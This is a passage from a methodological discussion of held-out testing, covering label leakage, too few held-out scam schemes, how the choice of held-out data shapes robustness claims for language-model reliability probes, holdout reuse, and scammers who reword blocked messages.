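Balachandran suggests a warning sign of leakage that requires no retraining of the underlying model. The sign is that a classifier with access to the labels separates the "new" class almost perfectly, but detectors without labels do poorly (an AUC below 0.65). In trials, it appeared in 18 of 20 cases with deliberate leaks and in one of 32 clean cases. The false alarm came from two image collections so similar that even a properly built test was hard.

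A more reliable check is to remove the suspect class from the detector's examples of normal data and fit the detector again. In the 20 trials, the best detector scored between 0.25 and 0.78 with the class included and between 0.81 and 1.00 without it. These trials reuse four image models, so their results aren't independent. Balachandran found no such leak in 24 standard pairs of image datasets, which suggests the mistake isn't widespread in that field.

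### Few scenarios and uncertain boundaries

A holdout may be well built and still include too few scenarios. Suppose the filter does acceptably on all *K* held-out schemes. If those schemes are a random sample of the schemes in circulation, the largest share of schemes that could still defeat the filter, at 95% confidence, is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/K}$$

This is about 14% for 20 schemes and 35% for seven. Dividing the same schemes in more ways doesn't help. There are 276 ways to choose two minipigs out of 24, but the study still has only 24 animals. Meyer and Pebesma make a similar point about maps, where a few clusters of sites give many long distances between points but little independent information about what changes over those distances. A simple check is to drop each scheme from the results in turn. If the preferred filter changes when one scheme is dropped, the test has too few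 schemes to support the choice.

The team also has to decide where one scheme ends and another begins. A fake toll charge could count as a new scheme or as the parcel-fee scam with a different excuse. Wadoux and colleagues call spatial holdouts highly subjective because the result depends on how researchers draw the blocks and how wide a gap they leave. Fomin's probe scored much lower on direct harmful requests when he held out the whole category instead of one dataset at a time. The team should run the test with both narrow and broad definitions of a scheme, and publish both scores if they differ.

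### How the choice of held-out data shapes the claim

Stacey and colleagues show how much can depend on this choice. They kept the amount of training data fixed and changed its source. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on three short-answer question datasets. A score of 1 means a method ranks the model's answers by reliability as well as possible, and 0 means its ranking is no better than chance.

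| Training data | Simple probe | Hybrid method | Llama's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training examples | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Nine other datasets, several tasks | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| Three datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

The right-hand column uses the probability that Llama assigned to its own answer. This method needs no training, so its score never changes. The hybrid method combines that probability with a trained probe. The hybrid loses nothing on held-out data in the second row but does worse than chance in the third, so testing it on only one of these rows could mislead.

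The rows aren't a clean scale from near to far because the settings mix changes in task, subject and answer length, as Stacey and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the "same task" dataset contains medical questions with much longer answers, which may be why the simple probe did worse with it than with data from a different task.

Their survey of earlier probe studies reports that 54% tested only one kind of shift, but their list of papers suggests a slightly lower figure. Of the 13 papers that tested any shift, six tested one kind and seven tested two. Three more papers tested none. Four of the six papers that tested one kind claimed to beat every method they compared, as did three of the seven that tested two. These numbers are too small to show that a narrower test makes success easier to claim, but many claims of robustness rest on one kind of shift, equivalent to a single row of a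 table like the one above.

Anyone who claims robustness should therefore say which shift they tested. To check whether the claim holds more widely, they can add a holdout that differs more from the training data and a baseline that needs no training. In this table, the baseline beat the simple probe in every held-out test, and only the hybrid method ever matched the baseline.

### Using the same holdout again

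If developers repeatedly choose between versions of a filter by their scores on the same held-out schemes, they gradually fit the filter to those schemes. In their exchange with Little and Varoquaux, Saeb and colleagues called this hidden reuse of held-out data the most important problem with holding out patients.

The effect can be large when the score is noisy. The earlier test with 10,000 messages from 20 schemes had a margin of error of ±4.2 points, or a standard error of about 2.1. Suppose the developers try 20 equally good versions. If the errors in their scores were independent, the highest-scoring version would appear about 1.87 standard errors, or 3.9 points, better than it is. Real versions fail on many of the same messages, which makes the exaggeration smaller.

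To detect this, the team can set aside a second group of schemes at the start and leave it unused until the filter is final. The two groups may differ in difficulty, so the team should then score both an early version and the final filter on each group and compare the improvements. If the final filter improves much more on the schemes the developers kept looking at, they have tuned it to those schemes. Saeb and colleagues recommend isolating the test data from the beginning, or repeating the study on new data with a plan registered in advance.

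Stacey and colleagues used a smaller version of this check. They chose between two variants of their method using results on one dataset, then also reported the average score without that dataset. In the test that used nine other datasets for training, excluding it lowered the chosen variant's average only from 0.61 to 0.59.

### An opponent who adapts

A holdout also leaves out the scammer who rewords a blocked message until it gets through. Suppose the filter catches 90% of messages from new schemes, and each rewording has an independent 10% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

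$$1 - 0.9^n$$

which is 65% after ten attempts. Real attempts aren't independent. A scammer who learns from each failure will do better than this, while one whose fraud the filter recognises by its evidence may never get through.

The team can't tell which of these is closer to the truth by splitting old messages, however it splits them. It has to show testers the filter's verdicts, let them reword blocked messages without removing the fraud, and count how many the filter still catches after a fixed number of attempts.
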